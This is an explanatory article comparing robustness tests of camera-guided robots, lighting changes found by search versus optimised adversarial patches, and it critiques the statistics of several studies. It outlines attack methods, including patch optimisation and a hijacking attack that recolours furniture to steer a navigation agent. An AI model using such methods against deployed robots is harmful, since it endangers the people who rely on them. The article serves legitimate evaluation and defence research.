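# Testing robots with ordinary changes such as lighting, or with adversarial patches and textures

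## How robots that see and act are tested for robustness

Robustness tests of camera-guided robots measure how often a robot still finishes its task after its surroundings change. Researchers run these tests on household navigation agents, robot arms and automated vehicles, but disagree about what to change. Some optimise a printed pattern until the robot fails. Others search for the room lighting that most harms the robot's performance. Still others vary light, camera position or object placement by fixed steps, without an attacker.

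A robot that fetches cups in a home might miss a cup one evening because the lamp is off. The next day, in good light, it might miss the same cup because somebody has put a printed patch on the table, a small square of coloured shapes in a pattern that an optimiser chose to make the robot fail. The lamp will be off on other evenings, so the first failure predicts more like it, which the owner can easily prevent. The patch may never appear again, but it shows that a scrap of paper can override everything else in the camera's view. An owner deciding how far to trust the robot near a hot stove might find that more worrying.

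### From image to action

The cup-fetching robot is an *embodied agent*: a robot, vehicle or simulated agent that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. Its *policy* is the learned function that maps its observations and its instruction to actions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, write the whole process in three equations:

$$o_t = r(E, s_t, l_t) \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, I) \qquad s_{t+1} = \Phi(s_t, a_t)$$

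At step $t$ the view $o_t$ depends on the environment $E$, the agent's pose $s_t$ and the light level $l_t$. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ from the views so far and the instruction $I$. This is called *closed-loop* operation because each action moves the agent to a new pose, which changes what it sees next. One run from start to finish is called a *rollout*, or an episode in most navigation papers.

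An agent in this loop can correct its errors as well as compound them. If it turns the wrong way in poor light, it may see the doorway a step later and recover, but it usually can't recover from an error in the last few steps. Li and colleagues therefore give late deviations more weight in their attack. A test on single photographs would miss both effects.

One of the two kinds of policy that recur in this literature is *vision-and-language navigation* (VLN), in which an agent moves through a scene by following a written or spoken instruction. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced the Room-to-Room dataset, the first VLN benchmark for real buildings. To succeed, the agent usually has to issue a stop command inside the goal region before it runs out of steps, so it fails if it walks through the goal and keeps going. Some tests also require the agent to pick something up at the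 end, which makes them similar to the cup errand.

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model is a policy built on a vision-language model that outputs robot actions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe the common design for a robot arm. The model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, the model they attacked, chooses each movement value from 256 bins, much as a language model chooses the next word. Neighbouring bins differ by about 0.007, so pushing the output into the next bin has almost no physical effect. An attacker has to cause large errors, or small ones that keep pointing in the same direction.

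Most of the testing happens in simulators. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017), in *AI2-THOR*, built one for indoor scenes, with 120 hand-designed rooms in its first version. The agent issues a command such as "move ahead", and a game engine carries it out, captures the screen and waits for the next command. They argued that real robots are too expensive, too slow and too likely to damage themselves or the room for learning methods that need thousands of trials. Simulators are also useful for robustness work because a tester can replay the same room from the same starting point and change only the lamp, which is not quite possible in a real kitchen.

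Robustness tests of robot arms usually use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in four suites. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tasks to study robots that learn one task after another, and robustness researchers later adopted them. Each task has an instruction, a distribution of starting layouts and a goal test, such as whether the bowl is in the drawer. Testers commonly run ten tasks fifty times each, for a total of 500 rollouts per suite, and report the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate.

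### Attacks, and how to count them

The term *adversarial example* has a broad and a narrow sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad sense, which covers any input that an attacker designed to make a model err, whatever it looks like. Much of the literature uses the narrow sense, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) formulates the narrow sense as a search for the most deceptive image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. This formulation does not suit a robot in a kitchen, where an attacker who can only rearrange the room cannot adjust the camera's pixels one by one. Physical attacks on robots therefore tend to be visible, and are limited in size or place rather than in visibility.

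An *adversarial patch* is a limited region of an image, often printable, that has been optimised to make the model err. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) caps the patch's area and pastes it at random positions during optimisation, so that a single "universal" patch works across moments, viewpoints and scenes. A *texture attack* optimises the surface appearance of an object or a wall in the same way.

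An attack on a robot assumes a *threat model*, a statement of who or what causes the change and with what goal, knowledge, access and resources. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives an unusually explicit one. The attacker may place one patch in the robot's view but may not alter the model's weights, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The attack is *targeted*, meaning that the patch should produce an action the attacker has chosen, whereas an *untargeted* attack succeeds if it causes any error.

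With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can compute which change to each pixel hurts performance most. With *black-box* access, the attacker has neither and must either submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build the attack on one model and hope that it transfers to another. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests this kind of transfer in closed loop on five robot policies. Black-box attackers can have different amounts of information. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* sees the policy's predicted actions, and the one that Li and colleagues assume learns the agent's position and heading after every query. An owner testing her own robot can easily get this information, but a hostile visitor would probably have less access.

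To score an attack, navigation papers usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR). Li and colleagues define it over the episodes that the agent normally solves:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{episodes that succeed in the clean scene and fail under attack}}{\text{episodes that succeed in the clean scene}}$$

Suppose an agent solves 110 of 200 episodes in the clean scene, and 66 of those 110 fail under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is 66/110, or 60%. If the 90 episodes it failed in the clean scene fail again, the failure rate under attack is 156/200, or 78%. The same test can produce both figures, so an ASR from one paper is not directly comparable with a failure rate from another.

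The formula also gives exactly zero for "no attack" by construction, although an agent with any randomness in its choices would fail some of those 110 episodes if they were rerun without an attack. An attack that gets many tries at each episode and stops at the first failure will therefore be credited with some failures that happened by chance.

### Three questions inside "realistic"

Li and colleagues object that patches and altered textures are contrived. They argue that a home robot will hardly ever encounter such patterns, so its errors under them have little practical relevance. The objection has some merit, but calling a test "contrived" or "realistic" combines the answers to three different questions.

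Robustness tests differ in whether they change something ordinary or unusual. *Ordinary variables*, such as light level and camera position, are properties of the scene or hardware that vary in normal use. A *contrived pattern* is a texture or patch that would rarely appear unless someone made it.

Test conditions also differ in how the tester chose the value. A *sampled condition* comes from a random draw or a fixed scale. For a *searched condition*, an optimiser tried many values and kept one that makes the policy fail. How the value was chosen is independent of how odd the condition looks. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, for example, optimises patches and also makes them look natural. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) place unaltered everyday pictures, barcodes and QR codes on the robot's table and use an optimiser only to find the worst spot for them, but they still call the result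 an adversarial patch.

A tester can search for conditions that make a robot fail without assuming that anyone intends the failure. The *Eva-VLA* search uses an optimiser to find failures early, and the conditions it searches represent physical variation that nobody controls. Conversely, someone who wants the robot to fail can switch off a lamp without optimising anything. Surveys can blur this distinction; *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, by Wang, Hu and Mu, for example, classifies both patches and lighting changes as "physical attacks".

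The first two questions combine to give four tests: random room light, room light chosen by search, a random poster and an optimised patch. Between them, two teams have run versions of all four on the same OpenVLA variants in LIBERO. These variants fail 23.5% of the time in an unchanged scene. The light figures come from *Eva-VLA* by Liu and colleagues, and the patch figures come from Wang and colleagues.

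| Failure rate of OpenVLA | Sampled | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variable | random light: 38.0% | searched light: 63.0% |
| Unusual pattern | random-noise patch: 28.3% | optimised patch: up to 100% |

Posters are an awkward case because printed pictures are common in homes but less common on the table where a robot is working, so a patch of random noise stands in for the poster here. The ordinary pictures in *Eva-VLA* are closer to a real poster. The failure rate was 33.0% when they were placed at random and 71.0% when their positions were chosen by search.

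Looking strange does little harm by itself on this model. The noise patch is the oddest-looking change in the sampled column, yet it did less harm than random light. Searching for harmful patches or lighting did far more. I would not rely on the exact gaps, because the two teams chose their own ranges and the light was a bright spot with adjustable position, spread and intensity, while a household lamp mostly just turns on and off. The searches were also unequal, since the patch optimiser used gradients and could adjust every pixel of the patch, while the light optimiser could adjust only four numbers and had no gradients.

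The table's categories do not sort the changes by intent. Random lighting and a stray poster can occur without anyone meaning harm. A light level found by search could occur by accident or be set on purpose. Only the optimised patch practically requires someone who wants the robot to fail, because the chance of such a pattern appearing by accident is negligible.

### Average-case and worst-case failure

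Sampled and searched tests also estimate different quantities. Write $f(c)$ for the probability that a policy fails under condition $c$. *Average-case failure* is the mean of $f$ over a distribution $D$ of conditions, and *worst-case failure* is the maximum of $f$ over a permitted set $C$:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[f(c)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst} = \max_{c \in C} f(c)$$

A standard LIBERO score is already an average of this kind, taken over a narrow distribution of starting layouts. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Here are two invented policies for the cup errand under five lighting conditions:

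| Condition | Policy A fails | Policy B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4% | 28% |
| Ceiling light | 5% | 29% |
| Desk lamp | 6% | 30% |
| Curtains drawn | 10% | 31% |
| Lamp off at night | 75% | 37% |
| **Mean, equal weights** | **20%** | **31%** |
| **Maximum** | **75%** | **37%** |

Policy A is better on average but much worse in its worst case. Both comparisons depend on the tester's choices. If the owner removes "lamp off" from the permitted set because she will always leave a light on, the maxima become 10% and 31%, and A is better on both measures. If instead the lamp is off for half of all errands, the averages become about 41% and 33%, and A is worse on both. The averages are equal when the lamp is off about 38% of the time. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) raises the same problem for image classifiers, where a worst-case score depends heavily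 on which cases are in the set and a mean depends on how the tester draws them.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) regard average-case training as brittle and worst-case training as overly conservative, so they seek robustness to most perturbations instead of all. In the example, ignoring each policy's worst condition out of five gives A a score of 10% and B 31%. The paper's experiments were on image classification and don't show whether this compromise suits robots.

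The ranking of real policies also changes between random and searched test conditions. In *Eva-VLA*, with ordinary pictures at random positions on the table, UniVLA failed 14.3% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, failed 21.0%. At positions found by search, UniVLA failed more often than OpenVLA-OFT, at 63.8% against 56.0%. When the objects were rotated, a third policy, π0.5, failed less often than OpenVLA-OFT under random rotations (35% against 42%) but more often under searched ones (86% against 68%).

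A failure rate found by search is only a lower bound on the true maximum, since a better optimiser might find a worse condition. "Worst" can also mean either the worst single condition for the whole test or the worst condition for each episode. If dim light makes the robot fail half the episodes and glare makes it fail the other half, no single light level causes more than 50% of episodes to fail, but a search that can pick a new level for each episode makes them all fail. Li and colleagues search separately for each episode, so their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of normally solved episodes for which the search found some light that made the robot fail. An owner who sets the lamp once for the evening needs the failure rate under the worst single light level instead.

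## The case for testing with ordinary conditions such as lighting

Li and colleagues posted their lighting attack in November 2025. They motivate it with an argument about which failures matter, and that argument could be sound even if the attack's results were not.

The case for testing with ordinary conditions starts from the claim that textures produced by an optimiser hardly ever appear in homes. The optimiser sets the colours of thousands of pixels together, and no ordinary wallpaper would match them by accident. Li and colleagues cite no survey of walls in homes, but few readers would dispute the claim.

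They then infer that errors on such textures have "limited practical relevance". The inference works if relevance means expected failures, that is, the average-case failure rate multiplied by the number of errands $N$:

$$N \sum_c D(c)\, f(c)$$

An optimised texture can raise the failure probability $f(c)$ to 1, but it adds almost nothing to the overall failure rate, $\sum_c D(c) f(c)$, if $D(c)$, the share of errands under that condition, is practically zero. This reasoning holds when the robot would only meet the texture by accident. If somebody deliberately prints the texture, $D(c)$ depends on that person's plans rather than on how rooms are usually decorated, so it can't be assumed to be near zero.

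Light, in contrast, varies in every home, so several light levels will each have a sizeable $D(c)$. If the cup-fetching robot runs 300 errands a year, 60 of them with the lamp off, and fails half of those 60, its owner can expect 30 failed errands a year from that condition alone.

The argument also depends on $f(c)$ being higher at some common light levels than at others. Only an experiment can show this, which is why the attack is needed.

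Li and colleagues also object that the earlier texture and patch attacks on navigation agents needed the policy's weights, which an outsider would rarely have. This objection concerns attackers, so it fits poorly with an argument about conditions that arise without an attacker, and a manufacturer that tests its own robot already has the weights.

The argument also does not fully support the attack, because it favours testing each light level in proportion to how often it occurs, whereas the attack looks for the light that does the most harm. Changes of light are common, but a particular sequence of twenty switches may be nearly as rare as an optimised patch. The relevance of that sequence depends on its own $D(c)$, which may be tiny.

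### How the attack chooses the light

The attack has a static and a dynamic mode. In the static mode the attacker controls one number, the intensity of a single light that affects the whole scene, and keeps it constant for an entire episode. By default the number can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.5. The search for a harmful value goes like this:

1. Run the episode at the starting intensity. If the agent fails, stop.
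2. Run the same episode twice more, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker. The default step is 0.05.
3. If the agent fails either run, stop and return that intensity.
4. If it succeeds in both, move one step towards the intensity with the larger loss. With a small probability, move the other way instead, so that the search does not get stuck.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the agent fails or the iterations run out.

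The loss measures how far the agent strayed from its goal, with more weight on later steps. For an episode of $\hat{T}$ steps, with the agent at position $p_t$ at step $t$ and the goal at $G$, it is

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{\hat{T}} \frac{t}{\hat{T}}\,\lVert p_t - G \rVert_2$$

Suppose an agent takes four steps and is 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres from the goal after each one. The weights are ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, so the loss is 5. A detour that adds two metres to the distance at the second step raises the loss to 6, while one that adds two metres at the last step raises it to 7. The loss also grows with the number of steps because the sum is not divided by the episode's length, so the search favours lighting that slows the agent as well as lighting that sends it the wrong way.

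The dynamic mode starts from the intensity that the static search returned and lets the attacker switch between that level and zero during the episode. Trying every possible switch with a full rollout would take too long, and after several switches nobody could tell which of them caused the failure. Li and colleagues therefore look only one step ahead. At each step the attacker feeds the policy the current view under both lights, obtains an action for each, and works out where the agent would be facing afterwards. With $\beta$ for the angle between the agent's heading and the straight line to the goal, the rule is to switch when

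$$\beta_{t+1}^{\text{switched}} - \beta_{t+1}^{\text{current}} > 0$$

If the agent would turn 6° towards the goal under the current light but 30° away from it after a switch, the attacker switches the light. This rule is crude in a house with several rooms, because the way to a doorway often leads away from the goal for a while, so a growing angle can mean that the agent is on the right route.

### Two related policies and three tasks

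Li and colleagues ran the attack in AI2-THOR on two policies, SPOC and FLaRe. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained SPOC to imitate a planner that knows the shortest path through a simulated house. SPOC receives an instruction and images from two colour cameras, one facing forwards and one facing the arm, but has no map or depth sensor. It chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm or turning by 6° or 30°. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) created FLaRe by training SPOC further with reinforcement learning, with a reward only for finishing the task. Because the two policies share an architecture and much of their training, a weakness in both is less evidence of a general problem than a weakness in two unrelated designs would be.

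The tasks come from CHORES, a benchmark that Ehsani and colleagues introduced with SPOC. In ObjectNav, the agent finds an object of a given type, such as a mug. In Fetch, it must also pick the object up, as in the cup errand. In RoomVisit, it must enter every room. RoomVisit therefore has no single goal position, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they computed the distance $\lVert p_t - G \rVert$ for it.

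They compared the attack with two baselines. One draws a light intensity at random for each episode and holds it constant. The other is a black-box texture attack that alters the walls with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the more harmful textures and recombines them. The attack success rates (ASR) were:

| Policy and task | Random light | Searched wall texture | Searched constant light | Constant light, then switching |
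|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, ObjectNav | 23.23% | 54.90% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, Fetch | 75.00% | 87.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SPOC, RoomVisit | 23.75% | 50.62% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, ObjectNav | 12.20% | 37.57% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 17.27% | 53.98% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, RoomVisit | 15.08% | 45.53% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

Taken at face value, the results show that lighting chosen by search does more harm than wall textures chosen by search in every comparison, and that switching the light at well-chosen times usually does much more harm still. Li and colleagues conclude that lighting attacks exploit fundamental weaknesses in visual perception.

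### Failures that would have happened anyway

The static search gives the agent two new chances to fail in every iteration and ends at the first failure. Li and colleagues report no control that runs the episode just as often with the light unchanged, and they do not say how many iterations they allowed.

This can be a problem because an unchanged episode may end differently when SPOC repeats it. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every action, and the agent samples an action according to those probabilities. Ehsani and colleagues also apply random colour jitter, blurring and cropping to every camera image, in both training and testing. Li and colleagues used the published models with their standard inference procedure, so two runs in the same light can differ.

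Suppose that light had no effect at all and that every normally solved episode had a 90% chance of succeeding again. Ten reruns, the equivalent of five iterations, would produce at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. That is already more than the 60.38% for searched light on SPOC's ObjectNav. The number grows quickly with the number of tries:

| Chance of failure on one rerun | 10 reruns | 20 reruns | 40 reruns |
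|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 7% | 52% | 77% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

How often SPOC fails on a rerun is unknown, but the published percentages suggest that its results vary between runs. Each ASR is a fraction of the episodes SPOC normally solves. For ObjectNav, that number should be near 110, since Ehsani and colleagues report 55% success on 200 episodes. Only certain fractions with a denominator near 110 round to the published figures. The default search's 60.38% fits 64/106, and two other settings of the same search, with 56.73% and 58.10%, fit 59/104 and 61/105. The policy, the episodes and the clean scene should have been identical in all three, so the simplest explanation is that the clean runs came out differently each time. This is an inference from rounded numbers, because Li and colleagues do not report the counts, and they may have dropped a few episodes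 for some other reason.

If the inference is right, the spread of these counts gives a rough rerun failure rate. The figures for SPOC on ObjectNav, including the baselines and search settings, yield ten unambiguous counts between 99 and 106, with a variance of about 7.4. If the runs are independent, that variance equals the expected number of episodes that succeed once and then fail on a rerun. So about 7% of solved episodes would fail when rerun with nothing changed, though with only ten counts the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

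The table's estimate that a 7% rerun failure rate would produce 52% failures in ten tries by chance assumes that all solved episodes are equally fragile, which is the least favourable case. If one solved episode in five has a 50% chance of failing and the other four always succeed, the average failure rate on a single rerun is 10%, but only about 20% of the episodes fail at least once in ten reruns. Chance could therefore account for a modest part of the 60.38% or for nearly all of it. Running each unchanged episode as many times as the search did, with the same stopping rule, would show how much is due to chance.

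Some other results suggest that the number of tries mattered more than the light. When Li and colleagues cut the step size from 0.05 to 0.01, the search still made 51% of solved episodes fail, though ten iterations at that step size would have changed the intensity by at most 0.10 from its starting value. They attribute the lower figure to slow convergence, which is possible, but half of all solved episodes is a lot for a search over such a small range. The choice of loss also made little difference. On SPOC's RoomVisit, the time-weighted loss gave 52.44%, a loss based only on the agent's final position gave 51.28%, and an unweighted one gave 47.50%, a spread of about four episodes.

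The same pattern would appear if any tiny change in light made the policy act differently. The policy would really be sensitive to light, but to the robot's owner it would look just like unreliability, and leaving the lamp on would not help her.

SPOC's result on Fetch is the most striking in the table and probably the least informative. SPOC solves only 14% of Fetch episodes in the clean scene, about 24 of 172, so the 100% most likely refers to those episodes. If every Fetch episode had the same 14% chance of success, 86% of the solved ones would fail on a rerun in unchanged light, compared with the 75% that failed under random light. Many of SPOC's successes may have been lucky, since Ehsani and colleagues found that even when the agent was close to the object, it failed to pick it up 29% of the time, mostly because the arm knocked the object over or just missed it.

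A similar effect may affect the whole random-light column. Going by the success rates that Ehsani and colleagues and Hu and colleagues published, ASR under random light rises without exception as clean success falls across the six combinations, from FLaRe on ObjectNav, with 85% clean success and the lowest ASR, to SPOC on Fetch. A policy that succeeds by luck will repeat its successes less often under any condition, even when nothing changes, though policies that seldom fail in ordinary light may also cope better with unusual light.

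The comparison with textures also has problems. On SPOC's ObjectNav, the two searches differ by about five percentage points on roughly 100 episodes, which is within sampling error, and on RoomVisit they differ by two points. FLaRe shows larger gaps of 10 to 15 points in favour of light, but Li and colleagues do not report how many tries the genetic algorithm had, so these gaps could come from unequal budgets. They also did not test random wall textures, which would have shown how much of the texture result came from the search.

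### The sweep over 21 light levels

Before building the attack, Li and colleagues ran a simpler test that involved no search. They tested SPOC on the same 200 ObjectNav episodes at light intensities from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, and the best and worst of the 21 levels were nearly ten percentage points apart. They interpreted the irregularity as a sign that light affects the policy nonlinearly, but random variation between runs would also look irregular.

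Whether ten points is a lot depends on how much the results vary by chance. The episodes were the same at every light level, so differences in their difficulty largely cancel, leaving the variation between reruns. If light had no effect, that variation would typically produce a gap between the best and worst of the 21 results of about 5 points at a rerun failure rate of 7%, and about 9 points at 23%. With a fresh set of 200 episodes at each level, a success rate near 55% would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and the gap would average about 13 points.

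SPOC also showed a rate of 23% under random light, where both chance and light could affect the result, so 23% is close to the upper limit for chance alone. The sweep therefore probably picked up some effect of light on SPOC. Repeating the test 21 times at one fixed light level would show how much of the gap is noise.

The random-light ASR of 23.23% is consistent with 23 failures among the 99 episodes the agent solved in the clean scene, or 11.5% of all 200 episodes. Yet no two light levels in the sweep differed by as much as 11.5 percentage points in overall success. For both results to hold, the agent must have succeeded under random light in some episodes that it failed in the clean scene. The ASR leaves those episodes out, so the net change, which an owner would care about, is smaller.

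### Turning the lamp off once, or at every opportunity

The highest figure for SPOC on ObjectNav, 96.23%, comes from an attacker who may switch the light as often as the rule allows. Li and colleagues also tested limits of one, two and three switches, as well as a version that made the same number of switches as the unlimited attack but at random moments. The episode counts in this table are inferred from the percentages:

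| Switching in SPOC's ObjectNav episodes | ASR | Failed episodes out of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| None (searched constant light) | 60.38% | 64 |
| One switch | 63.21% | 67 |
| Two switches | 63.21% | 67 |
| Three switches | 65.09% | 69 |
| Unlimited number, random moments | 85.85% | 91 |
| Unlimited number, chosen moments | 96.23% | 102 |

These figures seem to include the failures from the static search. On SPOC's Fetch task, the average episode length is 367.97 steps both with and without the dynamic mode, which suggests that Li and colleagues switched the light only in episodes where the static search had not caused a failure. If so, the dynamic mode was tested on the 42 remaining ObjectNav episodes, and one switch made 3 of them fail while unlimited switching made 38 fail.

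Constant flicker evidently disturbs SPOC. Chance is unlikely to explain 38 failures out of 42 when a run with a single switch produced only 3. Most of the harm doesn't depend on clever timing, since random switching at the same rate made 27 of the 42 fail.

The advantage of switching the light at chosen moments rather than random ones may be partly an artefact. The attacker draws one action under each light and picks the light with the worse result. If the agent then carries out the action already drawn under that light, the attacker is choosing the worse of two random draws at every step, and the agent would drift off course even if the light had no effect. The problem disappears if the agent draws a new action after the switch. Li and colleagues do not say which they did.

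Li and colleagues justify the dynamic mode by household habits, in which lights stay steady for long periods and sometimes go on or off. One to three switches per episode fits that description, but the unlimited mode does not, although they don't report how many switches it used. A faulty bulb is perhaps the nearest household equivalent, but its flicker isn't timed to the moments when the robot is about to turn the wrong way. In SPOC's ObjectNav episodes, the lighting that resembled normal use added a few percentage points to the failure rate, and the lighting that caused nearly universal failure was as contrived as many patches.

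The FLaRe results more strongly support testing with ordinary lighting. On Fetch, constant light chosen by search caused failures in about 75 of 109 solved episodes. Switching the light once caused failures in half of the remaining 34, bringing the total to 92, while unlimited random switching brought it only to 81. If the light starts on, a single switch leaves it off for the rest of the episode, as when somebody turns off the kitchen lamp and leaves while the robot is still looking for the cup. A common event therefore seems to cause many failures, although the attacker chose when to switch the lamp and a search had picked its starting intensity.

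The attacker in these experiments must know the agent's position and heading and the location of the goal, and must be able to replay an episode from the same start many times. In the dynamic mode, the attacker also needs to see the same moment under two different lights before choosing one. All this is easy in a simulator but practically impossible in a real kitchen, where nobody can return the robot to an earlier moment. The method therefore makes more sense as a tool for testers than as a model of a real attack, and its results apply to a real kitchen only to the extent that simulated light resembles what a real camera records.

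### What the light argument still needs

Despite these doubts, ordinary conditions still deserve testing because robots meet them often. Light varies in homes whether the static search accounts for 60% of failures or 20%. The attack was meant to estimate $f(c)$, the failure probability at common light levels. The plain sweep and the random-light baseline are more useful for this than the searched results, especially if a tester adds repeated runs in unchanged light. A robot's owner can then combine those failure rates with how often her lamp is on, dimmed or off.

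Other tests of navigation policies give mixed evidence. Ehsani and colleagues tried SPOC without further training in a six-room apartment with changing light, unfamiliar objects and textures that differed from the simulator's. It found its target in half of the 18 ObjectNav trials, against 55% in simulation, a difference of about one trial. Hu and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.7% for FLaRe on real robots, close to its 79.5% in simulation. These results would be unlikely if ordinary light routinely made the policies fail. But light was at most one of many things that changed in these trials, so they do not show how many failures a change in lighting would cause by itself. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, found that current vision-and-language navigation models generalise weakly to physically realistic robots,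 partly because of changes in lighting.

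## The case for testing with optimised patches and textures

How rarely an optimised patch would turn up by accident does not matter if somebody prints one and lays it on the table. If people place a patch on a share $q$ of the robot's errands, the extra failures over $N$ errands are

$$N\,q\,\bigl(f(\text{patch}) - f(\text{no patch})\bigr)$$

Attackers also search for patterns that cause failures instead of sampling at random. A lock that one key in a million opens is safe from people who try keys at random, but not from someone who has worked out the shape of that key. The security argument for worst-case testing is that the failure rate that matters is the highest one an attacker can find, and an average over all patterns is almost no guide to it.

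One objection is that optimised patches may be so rare that $q$ is tiny. Suppose the cup-fetching robot runs 300 errands a year and normally fails one in ten. If a visitor leaves a perfectly effective patch in view for a week, it affects about six errands and causes about five extra failures. The unlit lamp, which made half of 60 errands fail, caused 24 extra failures. On these numbers, the patch matters less than the lamp unless each failure it causes is about five times as harmful.

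Some patches are designed to make a robot take a particular wrong action, whereas poor light usually makes it miss the object it is reaching for, such as a cup. The same printed patch may also work in other rooms and on other robots, and searching for an effective patch may expose a weakness that random trials would never hit. Researchers have tested all of these claims, with mixed results.

### How an optimiser makes a patch

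*When Robots Obey the Patch* writes the image that the robot sees as

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M_T) \odot x + M_T \odot R(\delta; T), \qquad \text{area}(\delta) < \rho$$

Here $x$ is the camera image, $\delta$ is the patch and $T$ is a placement (position, rotation and skew). $R(\delta;T)$ is the patch drawn in that placement. The mask $M_T$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can therefore use any colours inside the patch but cannot change the camera's pixels outside it.

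The area limit $\rho$ strongly affects the result. A common patch size is 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of the area. Without a patch, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of its LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell to 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Some of this decline may come from larger patches hiding more of the table, since the comparison did not include blank patches of the same sizes to rule this out.

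Because a single patch has to work from many viewpoints, the optimiser maximises an average over images and random placements:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\bigl[J(\tilde{x})\bigr]$$

$J$ measures how well the attack works on one image. The result is a worst case over patterns but only an average over positions, so an attacker who also picks the position can do more harm. *One Patch, Many Policies* found that patches associated with a task object disrupted the robot more than patches elsewhere on the table.

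*One Patch, Many Policies* models its patch as a 25 cm square lying on the table, works out the square's outline in both of the robot's cameras, and hides it wherever an object is closer to the lens. Simply pasting a square onto the image would ignore perspective and any objects in front of the patch. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) rendered a patched television from 20 viewpoints during optimisation. An object detector then missed the television in 89.26% of test views, compared with 74.38% for a patch optimised from a single viewpoint.

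### Steering a navigation agent

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, tried to do more than make an agent fail. They recoloured one piece of furniture, such as a sofa or a cabinet, so that an agent reaching it would drop its instruction and walk to a place that the attacker had picked. The agent, a policy called HAMT, moves between fixed points in scanned houses from the Room-to-Room dataset. The optimiser minimised

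$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(\hat{v}_t \mid I,\ \text{route so far},\ \text{views so far})$$

where $\hat{v}_t$ is the next point on the attacker's route and $I$ is the user's instruction. If the agent gives that point a probability of 5%, the term is about 3.0, and at 90% it is about 0.1. Yang and colleagues averaged this loss over many instructions and approach routes, and let each colour value move by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

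Yang and colleagues tested 273 episodes with new instructions. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 59 of them, compared with 10 in the unaltered houses, and its success on the original instructions fell from 82.42% to 53.85%. The attack added 78 failures and 49 arrivals at the attacker's destination, so it seems to have steered the agent in about six in ten of the extra failures and got it lost in the rest. Making the agent stop beside the furniture was easier, and worked in 75.98% of episodes, compared with 0.98% without the attack. On RxR, a dataset with longer routes, the agent stopped in only 25.20% of episodes, compared with 14.17% without the attack, which they attribute to the agent having learned to expect long routes.

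Yang and colleagues did not recolour the same furniture at random as a control. Random colours might well get an agent lost, but there is no reason to expect them to send it to one particular spot, so the sixfold rise in arrivals is fairly good evidence of steering. However, the attacker needed the policy's weights, a 3D model of the house and a set of typical routes through it. The team also optimised each piece of furniture separately and worked only in simulation.

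Chen and colleagues have a simpler aim for their patches, to hide the object the agent is looking for. The attacker needs the weights of the agent's object detector and a 3D model of the scene. In simulation, the patches reduced average navigation success across six kinds of object from 94.85% to 72.46%. The drop ranged from zero for a bed to 40 percentage points for a television.

The results for single objects are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues describe 100 episodes per object, but published rates such as 93.75% for the plant and 78.57% for the sofa are impossible with 100 episodes and instead fit 16 and 14. Even if there were only about 100 episodes in total, chance would be unlikely to explain the average drop.

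Chen and colleagues used random textures as a control only when testing the detector. It missed the television in 19.01% of views with no patch, in 15.70% to 29.75% with random textures of different opacity, and in 98.35% with the best patch. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 121 views, but they describe 100 held-out views, so the scores probably include the views used for optimisation. Even so, the pattern clearly mattered, since detection stayed roughly the same with random textures. Hiding an object from the detector did not always make the agent fail, as it still found the television in 60% of its episodes.

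### From actions to internal representations

The choice of $J$ determines what an attacker of a robot arm must know. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), which introduced the first patch attacks on OpenVLA, targets the policy's actions. One of its attacks pushes each action value as far as possible from the correct one, and another pushes the hand in a wrong direction. Both require the weights of the whole model, because the gradient must be computed from the action back to the pixels.

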